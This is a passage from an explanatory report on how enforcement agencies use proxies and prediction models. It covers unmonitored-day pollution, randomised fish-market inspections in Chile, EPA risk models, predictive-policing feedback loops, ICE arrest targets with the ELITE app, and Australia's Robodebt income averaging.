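In the example, the chance of inspection is 20% and the penalty is $100,000, so a firm with only the first two options would comply. But if inspectors always come on the same day of the month, the firm can run cleanly on that day for $3,000 a year and remove 90% of the risk. To make compliance the cheapest choice again, the agency would have to raise the penalty to $350,000 or make its visits unpredictable enough that spending the $3,000 would remove no more than 65% of the risk.

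A higher penalty can also make things worse for the agency. With a penalty of $12,500, this firm would break the rule openly, because avoiding detection would cost more than it saved. Raising the penalty to $100,000 would lead the firm to hide the violation, so the agency's records would improve while the pollution stayed much the same.

### Air quality on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep airborne particles below national limits. Many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, which costs about half as much as daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar before each year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings around 1,193 of these sites to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

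Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, monitored day. Ordinary working patterns can't explain this, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. In 490 cases where a site closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on those days rather than shifting it to other days.

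The gap was more than 7% after months in which fine particles had exceeded the annual limit, and Zou detected no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Factories would find it hard to coordinate this among themselves, but local governments track air quality daily and face penalties if their county fails to meet the standard. They also use public warnings to ask people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, and Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule affected the timing of about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied.

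A gap of 1.6% can matter to a county near the limit. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, sampling one day in six would understate the true average by about 1.3%. A county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic metre would record 14.9, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. But the satellite measures the whole column of air once each morning, so the gap in what people breathe over a full day could be larger or smaller.

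Local governments may also affect which days the record includes. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou 2021; journal version 2026) tested whether monitors tend to shut down when local governments have forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, it found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. In China, cities can also form business ties with the companies that run their monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signed a business contract with the monitoring company assigned to it.

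### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment run with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Sellers move between street markets in fixed groups, and the researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups to inspections. Inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule and others on days that changed from week to week. The researchers also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

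Inspection records would have missed any sales that sellers hid, so the researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for hake. The table shows how much each approach reduced the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with markets with no inspections or publicity.

| Approach | Reduction in stalls selling hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on a predictable schedule | 6.0 percentage points | 8.3 |
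| Visits on an unpredictable schedule | 19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Visits twice a week | 7.0 points | 9.5 |
| Visits once a week | 16.2 points | 9.0 |
| Publicity asking consumers to respect the ban | About 13 points | About 7 |

Both schedules had the same number of visits per week, so the difference between them comes from timing. That difference is statistically significant, while the difference between one visit and two could easily be due to chance.

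Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model much like the one above, except that sellers start out knowing neither p nor g. Each visit raises a seller's estimate of the chance of another visit, which discourages selling. But sellers also learn from each visit how inspectors search, which makes fines easier to avoid. On a predictable schedule, they can also learn which of their markets are safe. The same sellers did sell more in markets where they had not met inspectors, but the fisheries service chose those markets itself, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one.

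By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were concealing it or passing it off as legal stock. The customers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. Inspections alone cut the open sale of fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, but hake sales of any kind fell by 13.0 points, a change that was not statistically significant. If the fisheries service had judged the programme by what was on display, it would have overestimated how many fish the programme saved.

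The experiment covered a single month, and the model's predictions for the long run are different. Once sellers have learned all they can about avoiding fines, more frequent visits deter them more. In the model, an agency with very few inspectors does best by always sending them to the same market, because spreading them across two would deter nobody in either.

### Random and chosen inspections in Gujarat

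Unpredictable inspections had much less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at 480 industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, and compared them with another 480 plants. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more.

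The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* reports fairly weak evidence that the extra inspections raised the share of pollution readings below the legal limit. It finds no significant effect on the share below various multiples of the limit. One would expect this pattern if a few plants just over the limit moved just under it while the heaviest polluters carried on as before.

According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the regulator often already knew which plants polluted most, and it typically penalises those plants. Extra random visits therefore went mostly to plants that faced little penalty. In the model, doubling p achieves little if F is close to zero. Most of the plants already had the equipment to cut their pollution, so the problem was getting them to use it.

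Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, so that they could compare random inspections with the regulator's own choices. When the regulator chose, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring could therefore reduce emissions further.

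The Chilean and Indian results are compatible because the Chilean experiment varied when inspectors came, while the Indian one varied which plants received extra visits. A regulator can send most of its inspectors to the plants it believes are dirtiest and still keep the dates unpredictable. The penalties also differed. In Chile, any seller caught with hake faced the same fine, whereas in Gujarat a plant slightly over the limit could expect milder treatment than one far over it.

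### Predicting which facilities will fail an inspection

The US Clean Water Act covers more than 300,000 facilities, and regulators inspect fewer than 10% of them in a given year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. In 2018, Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks used past inspections to train a model that predicts which facilities will fail an inspection. If regulators sent all their inspectors to the facilities with the highest predicted risk, they could expect to find more than seven times as many violations.

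That plan would leave most facilities with no chance of an inspection, and a facility that knew this would have little reason to comply. It would also ignore that each state has its own inspection budget. When the researchers gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept each state within its budget, the gain was smaller, with inspections finding about twice as many violations as they do now. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, a Stanford policy brief, gives this lower figure and recommends combining the predictions with local knowledge of which violations matter most.

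The EPA has since tested a similar idea in the field, with a model that predicts severe violations of hazardous waste rules. Past inspections covered only about 2% of sites, so it was hard to know whether the model would work at the others (the selective labels problem). From the historical data, the researchers predicted a 46% increase in the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a severe violation. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports a 79% increase in a national comparison with the EPA's own choices. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, which worked on the model, puts the increase at 82% and reports that the EPA decided to extend the approach nationwide.

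This is good evidence that the model finds more violations, but the hit rate doesn't measure how much waste or pollution the inspections prevent. An inspector might find a violation that the owner would have fixed the next week, or one that continues after the visit. If inspections lead more sites to comply, later inspections will also find fewer violations, so an agency that judged the model by its hit rate would rate it lower even though compliance had improved.

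The test compared the model with the EPA's existing choices before site owners had much chance to learn what leads the model to select a site. In Chile, sellers learned about a new inspection programme within weeks. Owners of waste sites might take longer, since visits are rarer, but the gain could still shrink as they adapt. Water regulators also rely on facilities to report their own discharges, which is the same difficulty OSHA has with injury figures.

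### How the definition of a violation shifts attention

Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, studied an EPA initiative to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act from its 2018 level between 2019 and 2022. A facility can receive this status for exceeding its discharge limits repeatedly or by a wide margin, or for sending in its monitoring reports late or not at all.

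In fiscal 2018, 8,513 facilities within the scope of the initiative had the status, 4,529 of them because of a missing report and 2,983 because of excessive discharges. If all the missing reports had arrived and shown legal discharges, the total would have fallen by 53%, enough to meet the EPA's target without any facility polluting less. In practice, some of those reports would have shown illegal discharges, and regulators need the information. But a falling rate could still mostly reflect better reporting.

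The status also doesn't show how far a facility exceeds its limit. Benami and colleagues examined 1,590 permits in violation that recorded nitrogen discharges. The half closest to the limit accounted for 1.8% of the total excess, measured as a percentage over the limit, while a single permit accounted for 40%. An agency could therefore bring half of these facilities into compliance and remove almost none of the excess.

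To see how this choice affects targeting, the researchers trained two models on the same 27 inputs. One predicted whether a facility would have the violation status because of its discharges, and the other predicted how far it would exceed its limits. They then selected the same number of facilities with each model.

| Facilities selected | Ranked by chance of violation status | Ranked by size of excess |
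|---|---|---|
| Share with the violation status | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess, weighted across pollutants | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of nearby population | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

Ranking facilities by violation status instead of size of excess finds more violations but much less excess pollution. It also shifts selection towards rural areas with smaller minority populations, although the difference in minority share is modest and income did not clearly differ. Better prediction wouldn't remove the shift. With perfect predictions in place of the models' estimates, 13.5% of the facilities chosen by status were in areas the EPA flags as environmentally vulnerable, compared with 18.7% of those chosen by size of excess.

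The initiative's scope had a similar effect before any model ranked a facility. It covered individual permits, which a state writes for a single facility, and left out general permits, which cover many similar facilities. States differ in which kind they use, and 42% of the country's sewage treatment plants had general permits. Most facilities in the initiative were smaller ones with individual permits. On average, minorities made up 17% of the population around these smaller facilities, compared with 24% around facilities with general permits.

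How far a plant exceeds its limit is still a proxy for the harm it causes. The researchers' measure gives toxic pollutants more weight but otherwise treats equal percentages over the limit as equally bad. A plant that discharges 150 units against a limit of 100 counts the same as one that discharges 1,500 against a limit of 1,000, even if the second does far more damage to its river.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

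The IRS keeps its audit rules confidential to prevent gaming, which also makes them hard for outsiders to check. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite earlier research on incentive schemes suggesting that unpredictability and opacity both reduce gaming. But Benami and colleagues could test the water initiative's objective because they had the EPA's definitions and the facilities' discharge records. Chicago's published code likewise let researchers discover how heavily its restaurant model relied on the inspector.

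An agency can disclose some information about its targeting and withhold the rest. Outsiders needed to know what the water initiative counted as a violation and which facilities it covered to find its problems. They didn't need next month's inspection list or a model's exact weights, which would be more useful to a firm trying to avoid inspection.

Knowing the objective can still help a polluter. A facility far over its limit might notice that the initiative counts it the same as one slightly over, and conclude that it has no reason to make a partial improvement. But outside critics would want to expose that same flaw.

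The harm from disclosure also depends on how good the proxy is. If inspectors go where discharges are largest and can measure them reliably, a firm that wants to avoid inspection has to discharge less, which is what the agency wants. If inspectors target firms that report late, a firm can avoid them by reporting on time and keep polluting. Agencies with poor proxies therefore have the most to gain from secrecy and also most need outside scrutiny.

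Secrecy may not last. Nobody gave the Chilean fish sellers the inspection rules, but they learned from the visits. Zou considers replacing the six-day calendar with random dates drawn at the start of the year, but doubts that the dates would stay hidden from local polluters, given evidence that local governments help coordinate the polluters' response. If secret criteria leak this way, the best-connected firms benefit most.

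Outsiders can use independent measurements to check results without seeing the selection rule. Zou used satellites to measure air quality on days when the monitors were off, and the customers in Chile measured sales that inspectors missed. The E&E Lab is developing models for air and water inspections that use satellite data to detect when and where pollution occurs, which would make it harder for a facility to hide pollution by cleaning up only for inspections.

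## Police patrols and immigration arrests

A police force learns about crime from residents' reports and from what its officers see, so its records depend partly on where it sends those officers. Satellites can show pollution that inspectors miss, but nothing comparable records drug sales or car thefts.

### From crime records to patrol maps

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen next, and directs patrols there. The best-known system, PredPol, borrows its method from seismology, on the theory that a crime raises the risk of more crime nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres across. The expected rate of crime in square n at time t is:

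λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ. The size of the increase depends on θ, and ω determines how quickly it fades. Each morning the software re-estimates these values from the past 365 days of records and puts the 20 highest-ranked squares on a map for officers.

The model uses recorded crimes as a proxy for all crimes. If two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police discover 20 in the first and five in the second, the first will appear to have four times as many offences. Chicago's restaurant citations had the same flaw, since they depended on the inspector as well as on conditions in the kitchen.

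*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) used phone locations from 2017 to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 3.6% more time in neighbourhoods where the Black share of residents was ten percentage points higher. In the six cities with suitable arrest data, differences in police time accounted for about 55% of the gap in arrests between more and less Black neighbourhoods with similar characteristics, and more arrests per hour of police presence accounted for the rest. These are correlations, and police may spend more time in some places because of crime that the study's controls don't capture.

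### Simulated drug patrols in Oakland

Researchers need another source of data to measure how far police records depart from actual crime. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

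"To Predict and Serve?" applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity came from the records, since the first simulation assumed that extra patrols discovered no extra crime. A second simulation added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed those crimes back into the data. The algorithm's predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

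Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it doesn't forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that any police data can reflect uneven reporting or attention. She also defends placing drug offences where users live, because most drug use happens indoors and about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. Users' homes are a reasonable approximation for the location of possession offences but a poorer one for street dealing, so the true mismatch could be smaller than the simulation implies. The study is good evidence of what would happen if a force used these records to plan drug patrols, but Oakland's police never deployed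 the simulated system.

### How nearly equal areas can get unequal patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts it back. If the visit uncovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Each ball stands for a crime record, so A's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records.

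Suppose the areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely to come from either area. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A has a two-thirds chance of supplying the next discovery. After two discoveries the urn holds three red and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with a probability of one-third. Every possible split remains equally likely however long this continues, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols through early luck alone.

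A longer history reduces the effect of chance but preserves any imbalance it contains, as in the earlier example where 90% of shop inspections kept going to the north.

Now suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If x is B's share of the balls, the chance that the next added ball belongs to B is:

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

| B's share of the balls | Chance that the next added ball is B's |
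|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

The chance is always higher than B's current share, so that share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime. But this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, it takes more than two million recorded crimes for B to reach three-quarters of the balls. Over any realistic period, early luck and old records would matter more than a one-point difference in crime.

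Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate two Oakland areas with 609 and 379 past incidents and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. To represent discarded records, they gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each round. If patrols had matched the crime rates, 56.7% would have gone to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model instead converged on sending every patrol there.

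Whether this is a fault depends on the objective. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. A force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible should send its officer to B every day, so the urn's runaway behavior would serve that goal. When both areas have equal crime, however, the imbalance burdens one area's residents without uncovering any more crime.

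Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let s be A's true share of crime, r the rate of reported crime, d the rate of discovered crime, and w the weight the system gives each kind of record. A's long-run share of patrols is then:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ], where κ = wᵣ(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)]

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is 21. A gets 46.4% of patrols, slightly less than its 47.6% share of the crime. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. Reports therefore prevent most of the runaway effect in these examples if people in both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues make that assumption but point to considerable evidence against it.

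Their correction discards more records from the area that police visit more. If the officer makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B, the expected discoveries are 9 crimes in A and 1.1 in B. The system keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits, which is 10% for A's records and 90% for B's. That leaves an expected 0.9 records from A and 0.99 from B, the correct ratio of 10 to 11. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this correction kept forecasts around the correct shares, though still noisy. It adjusts only for the number of visits, so it can't help if officers notice or record a larger share of crime in one area than in the other.

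### Field trials in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the PredPol algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm separately mapped squares for officers to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police learn about mostly from victims.

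Over 510 days, 4.2% of these crimes occurred in the algorithm's squares on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% in the analysts' squares. Mohler and colleagues estimate that, with an average amount of patrol time, the algorithm's patrols cut crime by 7.4% compared with not patrolling the squares. The estimate for the analysts' patrols was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

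The study's estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes, describes the difference as statistically significant, which the study doesn't support.

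The 7.4% figure also comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, which the researchers didn't randomise. Officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, so low crime could have led to more patrols rather than resulted from them. Comparing days by which map was randomly chosen avoids this problem but shows little difference. Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 days with the algorithm and 347 on 62 days with the analyst. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial was too small to rule out a real difference of a few per cent.

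In the follow-up, Brantingham and colleagues used data from the same trial to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as they disclose in the published version. Across whole divisions, the researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests, and total arrests were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests rose sharply inside the squares.

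| Division | Arrests in analysts' squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Black share, analysts | Black share, algorithm | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures adjust for the smaller number of algorithm days. The researchers attribute the extra arrests to higher crime in the algorithm's squares, since arrests per reported crime were similar or lower. Shares can also stay the same when the number of arrests changes. Arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182 in the squares but fell slightly across whole divisions, from 2,245 to 2,164, so the algorithm may mainly have changed where arrests happened.

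The numbers are too small to rule out a meaningful shift in the ethnic mix within the squares. In Southwest, the Black share rose by six points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 17.

A trial of this design can detect whether replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's changes arrests that day, but not a bias that both maps share. If both maps send officers to neighbourhoods that past policing has made look worse, the comparison will show no difference. The Markup (2021) interprets the founders' argument as claiming only that the software was no worse than human analysts. Brantingham and colleagues say their study can't show whether arrests in general are biased. The study also didn't measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

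The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from crime on all days, including those with analyst patrols, so the trial did not produce two separate sets of records that could diverge over several years. A loop is also less likely for burglary than for drug possession, because victims can report a burglary even if no patrol is present. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for arrests or for crimes where officers have more discretion. The trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible on this point.

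The algorithm concentrated patrols on the same places. In Southwest, 97% of the squares it chose appeared on the map again the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the squares the analyst chose. Residents of the blocks the algorithm kept choosing could therefore see police much more often, even if the ethnic mix of arrests across the division stayed the same.

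Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023 after SoundThinking, another policing technology firm, took over parts of the business. The United States has no public register of police forces that use crime forecasts, so it is hard to say how common these forecasts are in 2026.

### Arrest targets in immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. In May 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said publicly that the administration wanted at least 3,000 ICE arrests a day. The administration later denied in court that this was a quota. Techdirt's *Courts Start Asking About The ICE Arrest Quota* (2025) criticises that denial as a pretence.

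ICE officers testified in December 2025, in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests, that they had orders to make eight arrests per team each day, according to IBTimes UK. Daily Astorian's *Federal judge blocks immigration agents from making warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026) describes the operation as targeting geographic areas instead of individuals. The testimony doesn't settle whether a formal national quota existed, since managers could set daily numbers for one operation without one. Pressure for numbers has continued. Hartley's *Secret Order to ICE Agents Revealed as Republicans Panic* (October 2026) reported a new goal that would set a weekly record for arrests under the administration.

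ICE made over 491,000 arrests and 483,200 deportations in fiscal 2026, according to Smith's *ICE Shatters Arrest and Deportation Records* (2026). That is about 1,350 arrests a day, less than half of Miller's figure. The pace was faster at times. ABC News' *ICE arrests 10,000 illegally in US in 5-day span* (2026) reports 10,000 arrests in five days around the start of July.

Whether the number of arrests is a good objective depends on the policy's purpose. Dinan (2026) reports that the administration insists officers should arrest people who are in the country illegally wherever they find them, including people they meet while looking for someone else. The previous administration largely ruled out these "collateral" arrests. A count of lawful arrests is fairly close to the purpose if the aim is to enforce immigration law against everyone who breaks it. If the aim is public safety, the count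 is a poor proxy, because arresting a farmworker with no criminal record adds as much to it as arresting someone convicted of a violent crime.

Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* (2026) notes that courts have repeatedly criticised quotas for the incentives they create. A count of arrests includes unlawful ones unless someone later subtracts them. More than 97,000 immigration detainees have petitioned federal courts to review their detention since Trump returned to office, according to Deese (2026), in *DOJ sends attorneys to districts flooded with ICE detention lawsuits*. A petition isn't proof of an unlawful arrest, but the number gives some idea of a burden that arrest totals leave out.

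ICE arrest records published by the Deportation Data Project show that the share of arrested people with a criminal conviction fell during 2025, while the share with neither a conviction nor a pending charge grew. This would be expected if officers had to make many more arrests and people with convictions were harder to find. But the number of convicted people arrested can rise even as their share falls, and a conviction can be for a minor offence. The change also doesn't show whether arrest targets, collateral arrests or software caused it.

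### Software that ranks addresses

The Oregon officers also testified that they had used ELITE, an application made by Palantir, which is working on the IRS's audit selection platform. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the application puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, and the data include Medicaid records, according to Fortune (2026).

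A confidence score is a proxy for how easily officers can find someone. Let qᵢ be the probability that person i lives at the listed address, and vᵢ the value of arresting that person. A team that wanted the most valuable arrests would look for places with a high total of qᵢvᵢ, whereas a target of eight arrests sets every vᵢ to one. Suppose a team can visit either the home of a man with a robbery conviction, whose score is 80%, or an apartment complex with 40 people on the map, each with a score of 25%. On average, 0.8 of the listed people live at the first address and ten at the second. A team that has to make eight arrests will choose the complex, even if nobody there has a criminal record.

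*Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony, reported by 404 Media, in which an ICE official described much the same reasoning. The official said officers would go to a denser area rather than to a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lives there. The paper also quotes a warning from Palantir that its software is not for mass prioritisation of locations, so officers appear to have used it in a way the company advised against.

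The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE as a source of standardised address data that is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions, according to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026). DHS therefore doesn't classify it as high-impact AI, a classification that would require stricter risk management. That description is hard to reconcile with the testimony if officers use the map to choose where to make arrests, even if they make each arrest decision themselves.

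Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit* describes one such operation in the farming town of Woodburn. Officers used the ELITE app to pick an apartment complex to watch, checked licence plates nearby, then stopped a van carrying farmworkers and detained seven people. An officer conceded that the app gave only probabilities and could be inaccurate. ICE arrested more than 30 people in Woodburn on 30 October 2025. According to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025), lawyers could reach only five of them, all of whom were later released.

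Michigan Public's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, issued a preliminary ruling ordering immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without warrants unless the person was likely to escape. ICE denied that it had a practice of such arrests. According to Dinan, the judge found that officers had asked too few questions to assess each person individually. A better address score couldn't fix that problem, because an address doesn't show whether a particular passenger in a van is likely to flee.

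### Separating the software from the orders

The evidence that directives shaped these arrests is stronger than the evidence that software did. Miller announced the 3,000-a-day goal in May 2025, and Palantir designed ELITE that September, according to a factsheet from the campaign group AFSC (2026). ELITE therefore can't explain the original push for more arrests. The order to make eight arrests a day and the policy of collateral arrests would also have encouraged officers to choose crowded places even if they had used only local knowledge.

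ELITE probably made such places easier to find. AFSC says ELITE helped ICE plan the Oregon operation, but nobody has published a comparison of similar teams with and without it, so its effect on the number or mix of arrests is unknown. ICE was also hiring, which could raise arrests regardless of the software. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that some new hires received access to ELITE before passing background checks, and that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment.

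Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues list other gaps in the public record, including the tool's accuracy, its exact data sources and how people review its results. Outsiders can't even check whether people with an 80% score live at the listed address 80% of the time. Because the tool uses health records, people may also avoid Medicaid or leave an old address on file, which would make the scores less accurate and could leave eligible families without medical care.

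*ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to add commercial data from LexisNexis to a Palantir system. Better data could spare some people a visit meant for a previous tenant. But even if ICE knew everyone's address, a team with a target of eight arrests would still have a reason to choose the apartment complex over the man with the robbery conviction.

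## Automated benefit debts in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

A benefit agency with a savings target can get closer to it by recording that someone owes money, even if they don't. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands set out to recover benefits that people shouldn't have received, and measured success by the money they saved or recovered. Tens of thousands of people in Michigan and the Netherlands, and hundreds of thousands in Australia, faced demands that were false or far out of proportion to any mistake they had made.

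### Averaged income in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid social security. A computer compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or the reply didn't resolve the mismatch, the department could assume that the person had earned the annual total evenly over the year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded repayment of the difference.

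Australian law ties these benefits to income in each fortnight, so averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, and stops at earnings of $1,100. Three people each earn $10,400 in a year and report it correctly. One is a student who claims only in the fortnights without work, and the other two claim all year.

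| Earnings over 26 fortnights | Benefit correctly paid | Benefit due on averaged income | Apparent debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker: $400 every fortnight | $9,100 | $9,100 | $0 |
| Student: $1,300 in each of 8 fortnights, nothing in the other 18 | $9,000 | $6,300 | $2,700 |
| Casual worker: $800 and nothing in alternate fortnights | $8,450 | $9,100 | None (seems underpaid by $650) |

If b(y) is the benefit due on fortnightly earnings y, n the number of fortnights on benefit and ȳ the average over the whole year, the apparent debt of someone who reported honestly is:

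Σ b(yₜ) − n × b(ȳ)

The student earned nothing while on benefit, but averaging assigns $400 of summer wages to each of those 18 fortnights. This cuts the benefit due by $150 a fortnight and creates a debt of $2,700. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If the casual worker had hidden some earnings and collected $650 too much, the averaged figures would match the payments.

Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about it in 2017 and could hardly believe the department was using it. Averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an article in Austaxpolicy.

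In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This was a strong reason not to rely on the method, although the percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing.

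Before Robodebt, staff used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that their income was regular. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so that the department no longer had to establish that someone had been overpaid. To avoid a debt, recipients had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, even though the department had legal powers to obtain salary records itself.

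### The savings forecast and the legal advice

The idea came from a compliance branch whose staff were under pressure to carry out more reviews. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it. Officials there repeated the objection in January 2015. In response, the Department of Human Services removed the references to averaging from its proposal but still planned to use the method.

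The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said there would be no change to how the department assessed income. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that this statement was likely to mislead ministers. Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Commission concluded that she had stayed silent even though she knew that the statement was misleading and that the government couldn't achieve the promised savings without averaging. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal position seemed to have changed.

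In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% didn't respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

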